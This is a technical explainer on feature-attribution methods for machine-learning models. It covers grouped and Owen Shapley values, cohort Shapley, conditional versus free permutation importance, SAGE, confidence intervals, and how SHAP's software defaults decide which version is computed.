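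Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer adding up the Shapley values of the features in a group, since the sums are generally not Shapley values of the game between groups and take longer to compute. But they don't weigh the fact that adding up lets an analyst try another grouping without a new calculation, or that a group's total doesn't depend on how the other features are grouped.

They also applied their method to 10,302 car insurance records. A random forest predicted whether a customer had made a claim, and the features formed three groups: personal information, track record and the car. For a father of two with a revoked licence and ten penalty points, track record raised the predicted probability most. For a 60-year-old doctor with three recent claims and a red sports car, personal information lowered it, while track record and, to a lesser extent, the car raised it. These explanations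 are easy to read and plausible, but the example doesn't test whether they are right. The features are grouped by meaning, so the car's value and the driver's income are in different groups although they are probably correlated. The interventional version could therefore give the groups different credits.

### Dividing a group's credit among its members

Someone who needs credits for single features can divide each group's credit in a second step. The usual rule is the Owen value, after the game theorist Guillermo Owen. It averages marginal contributions only over orders in which the members of each group come one directly after another. If feature $i$ belongs to group $G$, which has $s$ members, and there are $m$ groups, then

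$$\phi_i^{\text{Owen}} = \sum_{R}\ \sum_{T \subseteq G \setminus \{i\}} \frac{r!\,(m-r-1)!}{m!}\;\frac{t!\,(s-t-1)!}{s!}\;\bigl[v(Q_R \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_R \cup T)\bigr].$$

Here $R$ runs over all collections of other groups, $r$ is the number of groups in $R$, $Q_R$ is the set of their features, and $t$ is the number of features in $T$. The formula uses one Shapley weight for the groups and another for the features within $G$. The members' credits add up to what their group would get as a single player.

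In the example with the copy, $x_1$ and $x_3$ must be neighbors, which excludes the two of the six orders that have $x_2$ in the middle. In the conditional version, $x_2$ gets the full credit in both excluded orders, so its share falls from 2/3 to 1/2. In the interventional version, it gets the full credit in only one of them, so its share stays at 1/2.

| Rule | Version | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ (unused copy) |
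|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | Interventional | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley | Conditional | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Owen | Interventional | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Owen | Conditional | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two-step Shapley | Both | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

With the Owen value, the marginal and conditional value functions disagree only within the group. Both give $x_2$ and the pair 1/2 each, but they differ on whether the copy gets half of the pair's credit. Using the Owen value therefore still requires choosing a value function, and *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) distinguishes marginal from conditional Owen values.

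The last row shows another rule, which Miroshnikov and colleagues use because it takes less computation. Each feature first gets its Shapley value in a game among the members of its group alone, and the members then share the rest of the group's credit equally. In the example, the value is zero without $x_2$, so $x_1$ and $x_3$ both get zero in the first step and split the pair's 1/2 equally, even in the interventional version. A feature that the model never uses therefore gets 1/4. Someone who chose the interventional version for its Dummy property would lose that property under this rule but keep it with the Owen value.

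Groups can also contain smaller groups. Clustering produces a tree with single features at the bottom and merged groups above them. One can divide the prediction among the top branches, then divide each branch's credit among its own branches, and so on down. Suppose a fourth feature $x_4$, also unused by the model and also independent of $x_2$, has a correlation of 0.6 with $x_1$, and every feature equals 1. The tree first joins $x_1$ with its copy, then adds $x_4$, and finally $x_2$. The conditional credits are 1/2 for $x_2$ and 1/2 for the other branch. Within that branch, $x_1$ and its copy together get 0.35, which is divided equally between them, and $x_4$ gets 0.15.

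Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the groups at some height of the tree are independent, both versions give the same values for those groups and for every larger group. The user can therefore read the tree from the top and stop where the two versions begin to differ.

### Do similar models get similar explanations?

Miroshnikov and colleagues tested how much grouping helps when models with nearly the same predictions get different interventional attributions. They simulated an outcome close to $3x_2x_3$, where $x_1$ was almost a function of $x_2$ and $x_3$ was independent of both. They then trained two kinds of tree model on the same 25,000 cases. One model did not use $x_1$, while the other relied heavily on it.

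The two models' predictions typically differed by 0.09 (root mean square). Their interventional attributions differed by 0.18 for $x_1$ and 0.19 for $x_2$, but by only 0.05 for the two features as a group. In a second test, five models were trained on data with slightly different noise and compared with the true function. Their attributions were off by up to 0.67 for $x_1$, but by at most 0.04 for the group.

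They also explained two models of credit card default that used 20 features and were about equally accurate. As they merged the features into 15, 12, 10 and then 6 groups, the two models' group credits differed less than their individual feature credits at every step. With six groups, the total difference in credits was about as large as the difference between the models' predictions. Some of this improvement is automatic, because if all the features were in one group, its credit would be the prediction minus its average, and the credits could differ only if the predictions did. The simulations are better evidence, because grouping two features there removed a large difference that came from those two alone, while the third feature stayed separate.

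### Choosing the groups

Jullum and colleagues describe two ways to group features, by what they mean and by how strongly they depend on each other. They say there is no gold standard and that explaining the same prediction with several groupings may help. Some groups are obvious, such as the yes-or-no columns that together encode one categorical feature, or the measurements in one stretch of a time series. Groups based on meaning are easier to explain to a customer, but the two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the groups are independent.

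The choice of dependence measure affects which features are clustered together. Ordinary correlation and Kendall's $\tau$ are both zero for a standard normal feature and its square, so Miroshnikov and colleagues use the maximal information coefficient, which also detects curved relationships. In a test with seven simulated features in three independent groups, clustering with this coefficient recovered all three groups. Clustering by ordinary correlation with the same cutoff missed a sine-shaped relationship and a noisy circle, and found six groups.

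Putting a feature in the wrong group can be worse than not grouping at all. If the analyst groups the copy $x_3$ with $x_2$ instead of $x_1$, the conditional version gives that group all the credit, 1, and $x_1$ none, because the group alone determines the output. The interventional version still gives each group 1/2. When the two versions split the credit this differently, the analyst should check whether a feature is in the wrong group.

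Grouping can change the credits even if all features are independent. For $f = x_1x_2x_3$ with independent features that average zero, each feature gets 1/3 at $(1,1,1)$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ form a group, the group gets 1/2 instead of 2/3, and $x_3$ rises to 1/2. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes a similar problem in valuing sets of training data, where an owner can raise a data set's total value by splitting it into several smaller ones. The paper calls this a shell company attack. Splitting a group of features can raise its total, as in this example, or lower it, as it did for the two copies in the conditional version. The groups should therefore be fixed before anyone sees the credits, especially if someone has an interest in making a feature look unimportant.

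Grouping also hides information about individual features. If sex and its proxies form one group, an auditor can learn how much the group matters but not whether the model uses the sex feature itself. Similarly, an engineer who groups two thermometers will not find out which one the controller uses. Answering these questions still requires the interventional credits of single features.

Recent papers score groups in several ways. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) uses the Owen value in a fraud detection example, treating related signals as one channel of evidence and then dividing the channel's credit among them. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) scores whole groups with its own measure, because dividing importance among near-duplicates can obscure a signal. *GRASP* (2026), a method for selecting features in medical data, scores a group by averaging its members'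 mean absolute SHAP values.

Averaging credits over a group's members penalizes redundancy. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, the mean absolute conditional credits are the same as at $(1,1)$. The pair of copies would score 1/6 and $x_2$ would score 2/3, although the pair and $x_2$ matter equally. With interventional credits, the scores would be 1/4 and 1/2. Treating the pair as one player gives the pair and $x_2$ 1/2 each with either kind of credit.

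### Averaging over similar cases

Unless the groups are independent, the interventional game between them still creates artificial inputs. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, use none at all. (Art Owen, the statistician, is not the Owen of the Owen value.) Their method, cohort Shapley, works as follows:

1. For each feature, choose a rule for when another case counts as similar to the explained one. For a category this can be the same value, and for a measurement a value within a set distance.
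2. For each coalition $S$, collect all cases in the data that are similar on every feature in $S$. This is the cohort. It always contains at least the explained case.
3. Take the model's average output over the cohort as $v(S)$, and put these values into the Shapley formula.

The method needs only the predictions for real cases and never has to run the model on new inputs. It needs no model if the recorded outcomes are used in place of the predictions.

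Cohort Shapley is a form of the conditional version. If similar means identical, it averages over matching rows, which is the method Sundararajan and Najmi criticized, so it too can credit features the model doesn't use. In the example with the copy, it gives the diluted credits of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 if the data contain all possible cases equally often. Treating $x_1$ and $x_3$ as one feature, on which a case is similar only if both values are similar, avoids the dilution.

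Mase and colleagues tested Cohort Shapley on a tree model that predicts house prices in 506 areas around Boston from 13 features. They explained the prediction for one area, 28.38, and compared the result with Baseline Shapley, whose baseline had the average value of every feature and a prediction of 13.43. Baseline Shapley gave the crime rate the largest credit, but this credit relied on an artificial input with a prediction of 14.17 that was unlike anything in the training data. Cohort Shapley ranked the crime rate among the least important features.

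Cohort Shapley ranked the share of land zoned for large lots among the three most important features, although the model hardly used it and Baseline Shapley gave it zero. Areas with much of this land rarely have a high share of lower-status residents, a feature the model does use. However, the two methods differ in both their reference prediction and their treatment of absent features, and the comparison does not show how cohort Shapley differs from the interventional version with a full set of background rows.

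Because the method can assign credit to a protected trait that the model never received, Mase and colleagues suggest using it to look for redlining, the practice of denying services to certain neighborhoods. They add that a large credit is not proof of redlining and should be investigated further.

The similarity rule can change the credits as much as the choice of groups can. In the example with the copy, if the rule for $x_3$ is so loose that every case counts as similar, knowing $x_3$ is useless. Its credit falls from 1/6 to 0, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 1/2 each. If the rules for all features are that loose, every cohort is the whole data set and all credits are zero. But if the rules are so strict that no other case is similar on even one feature, all features get the same credit.

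The rules also affect what the credits add up to. Their total is the average output of the final cohort, whose members are similar on every feature, minus the overall average. This equals the prediction minus the overall average only if the final cohort's average output equals the prediction, as it does when the cohort contains only the case being explained. Stricter rules make that more likely, but they also leave fewer cases in each cohort, which makes the averages less reliable.

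Mase and colleagues want subject-matter experts to choose how close two values must be to count as similar. In their own examples they used rules of thumb. For age and fare in data on 1,045 Titanic passengers, two values were similar if they differed by no more than a tenth of the feature's range. For the Boston data, the limit was a tenth of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which a few extreme values can't stretch. They leave open how finely to divide a continuous feature.

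## The same choice when ranking features for a whole data set

Anyone who ranks features for a whole data set must choose how to handle the features left out, whether the ranking averages local attributions, as in the gene experiment, or uses a measure designed for ranking. Statisticians debated one such measure, which shuffles the values within a column of the data table, years before SHAP existed.

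### Shuffling a column

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001, together with random forests. To find out how much a trained model relies on a feature, we measure the model's error, shuffle that feature's column so that each row gets another row's value, and measure the error again without retraining the model. The importance is the increase in error. In Breiman's version, each tree makes predictions only for rows that were not in its own training sample, and the importance is the average increase over all trees.

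Freely shuffling a feature's column replaces its values without regard to the other features, as the interventional value function does for absent features. Conditional permutation importance instead shuffles the column only among rows with the same values of the other features.

Take two standard normal features with correlation 0.9 and a model that uses only the first, $f = x_1$. The outcome is $x_1$ plus independent noise. The noise adds the same amount to the squared error before and after shuffling, so the increase is the average squared distance between $x_1$ and its replacement $x_1'$. Free shuffling makes the two independent, and

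$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_1 - x_1')^2\bigr] = 1 + 1 = 2.$$

If we shuffle $x_1$ only among rows with the same $x_2$, the original and shuffled values both vary around $0.9x_2$ with variance $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. The increase is then $2 \cdot 0.19 = 0.38$. Shuffling $x_2$ never changes the output, so $x_2$ scores zero either way.

### Shuffling within groups

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposed the conditional form because forests seemed to rank correlated features too high. In its example, hospitals with high rates of complications after surgery also have high death rates, but this correlation disappears among patients who are equally ill. So in a model that includes how ill the patients are, the complication rate should count for little.

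Shuffling can be treated as a statistical test. Free shuffling preserves the joint distribution of the data only if the feature is independent of both the outcome and the other features. A positive score can therefore come from dependence between features, which is of no interest here. Shuffling within groups tests only whether the feature is related to the outcome when the other features are known.

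However, a dependence between features can raise a feature's score only if the model uses that feature. If a model ignores $x_2$, the score of $x_2$ is zero, even if $x_2$ is strongly correlated with $x_1$. Random forests often use features that are merely correlated with an influential one, because a tree chooses each split from a random selection of features. If the influential feature is missing from that selection, a correlated one can take its place.

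Several continuous features rarely have exactly the same values in two rows, so Strobl and colleagues use the forest itself to form the groups:

1. Measure the tree's error on the rows outside its training sample.
2. Collect the points at which the tree splits the other features, and extend these cuts across the whole data set to form a grid.
3. Shuffle the feature only among rows in the same cell of the grid.
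4. Measure the error again, and average the increase over all trees.

In their simulations, the grid included only features whose correlation with the shuffled one was at least 0.2. The data had twelve features. Four had pairwise correlations of 0.9 and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0 in the formula for the outcome. Another four were uncorrelated and had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, so each correlated feature had a counterpart that should matter equally. With free shuffling, the correlated features scored much higher than their counterparts. With conditional shuffling, the features with coefficients of 5 and −5 scored about the same, but the correlated features with coefficients of 2 and 0 still scored somewhat too high.

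Exact conditional shuffling would not produce equal scores. In a model with exactly these coefficients, the other three correlated features leave only 13% of the variance of $x_1$ unexplained, so $x_1$ should get 13% of its counterpart's score. The forest's bias toward correlated features and the coarse grid probably explain why the scores were equal.

A later study, *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues, 2010), fits this explanation. It used larger trees, which produce finer grids. When the trees could choose from three or eight features at each split, the conditional scores were higher for the strong uncorrelated features than for the strong correlated ones. Neither kind of shuffling reproduced the pattern of the model that generated the data, and the conditional scores of the strong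 uncorrelated features varied widely.

On real data, the choice can change which features seem worth studying. Strobl and colleagues used 104 chemical properties to predict whether 310 short protein fragments would bind to a target. The top few properties stood out under both kinds of shuffling. But polarity at the third position rose from 11th place to 7th under conditional shuffling, overtaking two properties that had ranked higher partly because they were correlated with influential ones.

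### Why free shuffling inflates some scores

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) traced the inflated scores to the model's predictions for combinations of feature values it had never seen. A 2021 version, with Zhou as a third author, is titled *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes men as likely as women to be marked pregnant, and the importance score then depends on what the model predicts for pregnant men.

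Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients between 0 and 1.5. Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ could be dependent, with a correlation parameter of 0 or 0.9. They trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model on 2,000 cases, repeated this 50 times and ranked the features by free shuffling.

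With independent features, all three models ranked the features in the order of their coefficients. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked them above the three other features with the same coefficient, and often above one with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear model kept the correct order, which agrees with a theorem that freely shuffling a feature in a linear model gives it a score proportional to its squared coefficient times its variance, whatever the correlations. The inflated scores therefore come from a flexible model extrapolating on correlated features, not from correlation alone.

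A simpler simulation showed how this happens in a forest. The outcome was $x_1$ plus noise, $x_2$ was strongly correlated with $x_1$, and the training data formed a narrow band along the diagonal. Inside the band, the forest's predictions depended almost only on $x_1$, as they should. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, a tree can only reuse averages from the nearest end of the band, and some trees choose the average by splitting on $x_2$. Predictions in the corners therefore change with $x_2$, and free shuffling moves many rows there. Neural networks' predictions in the corners instead varied greatly between training runs.

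In a variant where $x_1$ and $x_2$ had smaller coefficients than the three reference features, the inflation disappeared in large samples when the correlation was weak. When the correlation was strong, the inflation shrank with more data but was still there at 5,000 cases.

Hooker and Mentch recommend four alternatives to free shuffling: draw new values of the feature given the other features, drop the feature and retrain the model, shuffle the feature and retrain, or draw it given the others and retrain. Each alternative needs at least one more model, either of the outcome or of the dependence between features. In the example with $f = x_1$, dropping $x_1$ leaves $0.9x_2$ as the best prediction and raises the squared error by 0.19, half the score from drawing $x_1$ given $x_2$. Their theorem gives the two methods that retrain on an altered column twice the score of dropping the feature.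 But a retrained linear model would give such a column a coefficient near zero, so these scores should also be 0.19, though the features rank the same either way.

They also compared free shuffling with shuffling and retraining on hourly bicycle rentals, using a random forest and 14 features. Temperature looked important under free shuffling but quite unimportant after retraining, presumably because other features contain much of the same information. An analyst who used free shuffling to select the top features could have kept temperature and dropped the year, which mattered more after retraining.

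The experiments are strong evidence about the cause of the inflated scores, but weaker evidence for the alternatives to free shuffling. Hooker and Mentch judge free shuffling by whether it recovers the order of the coefficients, and their alternatives don't recover it either. All four rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ below other features with the same coefficient, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ can partly replace each other. Hooker and Mentch acknowledge this effect and advise removing or shuffling pairs of features together and then retraining. Retraining also changes the question to whether the data contain a substitute for the feature, but an engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails needs to test the existing model.

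Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, still consider extrapolation a flaw of free shuffling. They propose conditional measures, including one based on knockoffs. Knockoffs are artificial columns that preserve a feature's relation to the other features but carry no further information about the outcome. They report that their methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

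### A scale from marginal to partial

Some researchers did not think free shuffling needed a correction. The letter *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* calls a high score for a feature that is merely correlated with an influential one "not outright wrong", because there are several concepts of importance. It also concedes that the name "conditional variable importance" may mislead.

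Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, took a similar view of the method Strobl had helped to invent. They describe a scale that runs from marginal importance, which is what a feature contributes to prediction without any other features, to partial importance, which is what it adds to all the others. No position on the scale is correct for every purpose. If a company has developed two screening tests for a disease and can afford to use only one, it should pick the test that predicts the disease better on its own. But if doctors already use an established test, the company should pick the one that adds more to it.

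They used a setting in the software to move along the scale. The program tests each pair of features for independence and conditions on a feature if one minus the test's p-value exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 1 it conditions on nothing, which is Breiman's method. At the old default of 0.2, it would condition on an unrelated feature about 80% of the time.

The old program also missed U-shaped relationships between continuous features, gave unstable scores, and conditioned on more features as the sample grew, even if their correlations were tiny. Debeer and Strobl's replacement, the R package permimp, selects the conditioning features separately for each tree, using the intervals into which the tree has divided each feature. It was more than ten times faster on the protein data and more stable in simulations, though sample size still has some influence. They set the default threshold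 to 0.95 and advise against going below 0.8, since lower thresholds reduced all the scores without changing the ranking. They also recommend computing scores at several thresholds, because how the scores change may be more informative than any one ranking.

Free shuffling is not quite at the marginal end of their scale, though. In the example with $f = x_1$, $x_2$ alone explains 81% of the output's variance, but its score under free shuffling is zero. A forest may give $x_2$ a positive score, but only to the extent that its trees split on it. The company choosing between two tests should therefore train a model on each test alone.

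### What a feature adds first, last and on average

Debeer and Strobl mention that various researchers want a measure of importance to combine both ends of the scale. The Shapley value does this by averaging over all orders. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, define the worth of a set of features as the variance of the best prediction of the output from those features:

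$$\text{val}(S) = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]\bigr).$$

The worth of all features together is the variance of the output, which the Shapley values divide into shares. For $f = x_1$ with correlation $\rho$, the worth of $x_1$ is 1, that of $x_2$ is $\rho^2$, and that of both is 1. The shares are therefore

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[1 + (1 - \rho^2)\bigr] = 1 - \frac{\rho^2}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[\rho^2 + 0\bigr] = \frac{\rho^2}{2},$$

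which come to 0.595 and 0.405 at $\rho = 0.9$.

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Free shuffling | 2 | 0 |
| Shuffling given the other feature | 0.38 | 0 |
| Variance added when the feature comes last | 0.19 | 0 |
| Variance added when the feature comes first | 1 | 0.81 |
| Conditional Shapley share | 0.595 | 0.405 |

Conditional shuffling measures twice what a feature adds when it comes last. An unused proxy adds nothing when it comes last, so conditional shuffling gives it no credit. The conditional Shapley share does give it credit, because it also counts the order in which the proxy comes first. A ranking called "conditional" may therefore include unused features or leave them out.

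The difference is largest for exact copies. If two features always agree and the model uses one or both, neither adds anything once the other is known, so conditional shuffling puts both at the bottom of the ranking even if they are the best predictors in the data. The conditional Shapley value gives them equal shares. Owen and Prieur illustrate this with $f = 10^6x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ always equals $10^6x_2$. They consider equal shares reasonable because $f$ is a function of either feature alone, even though $x_1$ looks far more important in the formula.

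They also prefer these shares to importances based on Hooker's split for dependent features, which can be negative and could then rank a feature the function uses below one it ignores. Like a perfect model's conditional shares of accuracy, the Shapley shares can't be negative. Regression analysts have long used the same idea. The LMG measure, named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold (1980), averages how much each feature improves a regression's fit over every order in which the features can be added.

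### SAGE

Owen and Prieur divide the variation of a model's output, whether or not the output is accurate. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, instead divide up the model's accuracy. Their method is SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), in which the worth of a coalition is the reduction in average loss compared with always predicting the average:

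$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\emptyset, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr].$$

Here $Y$ is the true outcome, $\ell$ is a loss such as the squared error, and $f_S$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known.

Ranking features by their effect on accuracy can give very different results from ranking them by their effect on the model's output. Suppose the model is $x_1 + x_2$ with independent standard normal features, but the outcome is $x_1$. Averaging absolute attributions ranks the two features equally. With squared error, SAGE gives $x_1$ a value of 1 and $x_2$ a value of −1, because $x_2$ only adds noise to the predictions.

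Computing $f_S$ requires choosing a value function. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with the conditional one because it stays closest to the full model and avoids impossible inputs. With this choice, if the model is the best possible one and the loss is cross-entropy, a feature's value is its average contribution to the information the features carry about the outcome.

However, their algorithm draws the absent features from their marginal distribution. They call this an approximation and acknowledge that it shifts the values away from the information in each feature and towards the model's mechanism. In the example with $f = x_1$, the conditional form gives 0.595 and 0.405, while the marginal form gives 1 and 0.

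The marginal form can also give negative values to useful features, as Frye and colleagues found for shares of accuracy. Take the earlier model $x_1 - 3x_2$ with a correlation of 0.8, and let the outcome be its output plus noise. In the marginal form, knowing $x_1$ raises the squared error, excluding noise, from 5.2 to 9, as shown earlier. The SAGE values sum to 5.2 in both forms, but they are −1.4 for $x_1$ and 6.6 for $x_2$ in the marginal form, and 1.16 and 4.04 in the conditional form.

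Covert and colleagues tested SAGE on five data sets by training new models on several thousand subsets of the features and checking how closely the summed importance of each subset's features tracked the new model's loss. SAGE had the highest correlation on three data sets, but its lead was small. On the bank marketing data, for example, SAGE reached 0.994 and permutation importance 0.992. Dropping one feature at a time and retraining did very badly on images of digits, with a correlation of −0.45, because no single pixel is indispensable.

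SAGE can also help find faulty data. Increasing the month by one in a test set of the bank data made the SAGE value for month fall well below its value in the validation data. The algorithm used marginal draws, so these results support the marginal form, not the conditional definition.

### Confidence intervals

An estimated ranking also needs a margin of error. Covert and colleagues provide intervals for the uncertainty from sampling coalitions and rows, and *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* covers global summaries of marginal attributions. The conditional form also requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* proposed intervals for this form in September 2026, but they cover the variance shares that Owen and Prieur define, not shares of accuracy.

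The method first corrects a bias that arises when we estimate the conditional average from $B$ random draws and square its distance from the model's output. Random error in the average makes the squared distance too large, so the importances are too large by a fraction of $1/B$, or 5% with the 20 draws used in the paper's experiments. To correct this, the method splits the draws into two halves, averages each half, and multiplies the two distances instead of squaring one. The errors of the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average.

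The method also splits the rows into three parts and explains each part with a dependence model fitted to the other two. Each row then contributes one estimate of a feature's importance, and the interval is the usual one for a mean.

One simulation ran both forms on the same data, with the model $2x_1 + x_3$ and an unused feature $x_2$ whose correlation with $x_1$ was 0.8. The true importance of $x_2$ is 1.28 in the conditional form and 0 in the marginal form. Over 60 runs with 500 cases each, the conditional interval for $x_2$ excluded zero every time, while the marginal interval excluded it in 5% of runs. As in the paper's other simulations with strong correlation, the conditional intervals contained the true value too rarely, 77% of the time for $x_1$ and 70% for $x_2$. The conditional intervals therefore reliably detected that $x_2$ carries information but did not reliably measure how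 much.

When features have correlations of about 0.9 or more, the paper recommends grouping them or estimating the standard error by repeatedly resampling the data. It also applies the method to data on the strength of 800 concrete samples, where age, cement and water ranked highest and all eight features were statistically significant. These are conditional importances, so the result does not show that the model uses all eight.

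The R package xplainfi computes both forms of SAGE, so an analyst can compare them. A feature with a clearly positive conditional value and a marginal value near zero is probably a proxy that the model hardly uses. The package's developers chose not to offer the intervals of Covert and colleagues as statistical inference, because nobody had established how often those intervals contain the true value. A separate R package, shapCopula, contains the code for the new conditional intervals.

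## Checking what the software computed and reporting it

An analyst who has chosen a version can still get a different one from a software package's default settings. In SHAP, the version depends on which explainer she calls and, for tree models, on whether she supplies background data.

### Current options and defaults

The table lists the defaults as of release 0.52.0, which came out in May 2026 according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026).

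| SHAP explainer | Default | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Interventional | None |
| Linear | Interventional | Conditional, with the "Impute" masker |
| Tree, with background data | Interventional | Path-dependent, on request |
| Tree, without background data | Path-dependent | None |

SHAP has deprecated the linear explainer's "correlation_dependent" option, and the value function now depends on the masker, the part of the program that fills in the absent features. The "Independent" and "Partition" maskers give interventional attributions for a linear model. A masker can also arrange correlated features in a hierarchy of groups, which other explainers use to compute Owen values.

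Two defaults in SHAP's kernel explainer affect the attributions. The first is the number of coalitions it evaluates, $2M + 2048$ for $M$ features. This covers every coalition for up to 11 features, but with 20 features it samples only about 2,000 out of more than a million. The second is feature selection. Since release 0.47.0 (March 2025), SHAP selects the top ten features and sets the attributions of the rest to zero, even if the model uses them. Earlier releases selected features by a different rule, and only when they had sampled less than 20% of the coalitions, so the same script can give different attributions in older and newer releases.

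Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) present *shapr*, the current R package for the conditional version. Almost all the other packages they list compute only the interventional version. Users of shapr can choose a sampling or a regression method and compare methods with built-in measures of accuracy. The wrapper shaprpy lets Python users run both versions on the same model.

### How path-dependent Tree SHAP works

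Path-dependent Tree SHAP needs no background data because a trained tree already stores how many training cases went down each branch. To find $v(S)$ for one tree, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start at the top of the tree with the explained input.
2. If a split uses a known feature, follow the branch that the input's value leads to.
3. If a split uses an absent feature, follow both branches and weight each by the share of the training cases at that split that went down it.
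4. Multiply the weights along each path, and add up the outputs at the ends of the paths with these weights.

For a model made of many trees, it adds up the results of the individual trees.

A small example shows that this gives neither of the two versions. Suppose there are 100 training cases with two binary features, 40 at $(0,0)$, 10 at $(0,1)$, 10 at $(1,0)$ and 40 at $(1,1)$. The model is a tree that splits on $x_1$, then splits the cases with $x_1 = 1$ on $x_2$. It outputs 1 if both features are 1, and 0 otherwise. We explain the input $(1,1)$.

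| Known features | Interventional | Conditional | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If only $x_1$ is known, the algorithm goes down the branch for $x_1 = 1$, where 40 of the 50 training cases have $x_2 = 1$, so the weight of 0.8 is the correct conditional probability. If only $x_2$ is known, the algorithm follows both branches of the first split and gives each a weight of 0.5, because half of all training cases went down each. But 80% of the cases with $x_2 = 1$ also have $x_1 = 1$, so the weight for that branch should be 0.8. The weights at a split reflect the known features above it but not those below it.

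The interventional and conditional attributions are both 0.3 for each feature, as expected when the model and the data are symmetric in the features. The path-dependent attributions are 0.45 for $x_1$ and 0.15 for $x_2$. A tree that splits on $x_2$ first makes the same predictions, but its path-dependent attributions are 0.15 and 0.45. If a model averages the two trees, the attributions are equal again, but the value for either feature alone is 0.65, halfway between the interventional and conditional values. With independent features, the split order no longer affects the attributions, because the shares are the same on every branch.

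A user reported the same fault in the GitHub thread *TreeSHAP is not exact*. He had trained a single tree on data that were symmetric in two features, and Tree SHAP gave the features unequal credit. A later comment cites a proof that the problem Tree SHAP is meant to solve is #P-hard, so nobody expects a fast exact algorithm for it. Tree SHAP is fast, so it can't be computing exact conditional values for every tree and every distribution.

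Tests on larger models also found problems with the path-dependent algorithm. In Frye and colleagues' test on a drug survey, conditional attributions matched the results of retraining, but Tree SHAP's did not. Jullum and colleagues describe the path-dependent algorithm as often severely biased for estimating conditional values, citing experiments by Aas and colleagues from a paper that Jullum co-wrote. Like the interventional version, though, the algorithm has the advantage of giving zero to any feature that no tree splits on.

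SHAP later made the interventional algorithm the default. In a GitHub reply, someone who appears to be the package's author confirmed this and cited the causal argument of Janzing and colleagues. But the change only affects people who supply background data. SHAP's older documentation already listed the path-dependent algorithm as the default when no background data is supplied. Release 0.47.0 kept this behavior under the name "auto". According to the current documentation, a later release will raise an error if someone requests the interventional algorithm without background data.

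The tree explainer in the shap package computes interventional values by default if the user supplies background data, and path-dependent values if the user passes only the model. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) correctly describes the interventional default as depending on background data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* leaves out this condition when it reports that recent releases default to the interventional version. The tree explainer in another package, shapiq, is path-dependent by default. If a paper reports SHAP values for a tree model but doesn't mention background data, readers can't tell which version it used.

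### Checks to run

As a first test, an analyst can train a depth-two tree on the 100 cases above and explain the input $(1,1)$ with the same settings as in the real analysis. Attributions of 0.45 and 0.15, in either order, mean that the software used the path-dependent algorithm. Attributions of 0.3 and 0.3 could be interventional or conditional, which other checks can distinguish.

| Check | Interventional | Conditional | Path-dependent |
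|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated feature that the model ignores | No credit | Credit | No credit |
| New background data | Attributions change | Attributions change after a new estimate | No change |
| Sum of the attributions | Correct | Correct | Correct |

One check is to add a feature that the model ignores. The analyst can wrap the model in a function that accepts one more column and discards it, and fill that column with a copy of an important feature plus a little noise. The interventional version gives the column zero, apart from sampling error, while the conditional version gives it credit. With the kernel explainer, the analyst should first raise the number of selected features from ten to the full number, because otherwise a zero may only mean that the column didn't make the top ten. The tree explainer needs the trees themselves rather than a wrapper, so the analyst should instead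 look at a column that no tree splits on. Retraining the model with the copy would defeat the purpose, since the new trees might use it.

**The stated reference plus the attributions should equal the model's output.** All three versions pass this check, but it catches other mistakes. The most common is probably a wrong scale. For a binary classifier trained with XGBoost, a widely used program for tree models, the tree explainer attributes log odds by default. If the reference is −1.5 and the attributions sum to 2, the log odds are 0.5 and the predicted probability is 62%. Someone who compares the 0.5 with the probability will think the software has failed. For a random forest from scikit-learn, another popular package, the explainer attributes probabilities instead.

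An analyst who meant to compare a refused applicant with approved ones can also check whether the explainer's reported reference equals the model's average output over the approved applicants. If the reference is instead the average over all the training data, the explainer didn't use the approved applicants alone.

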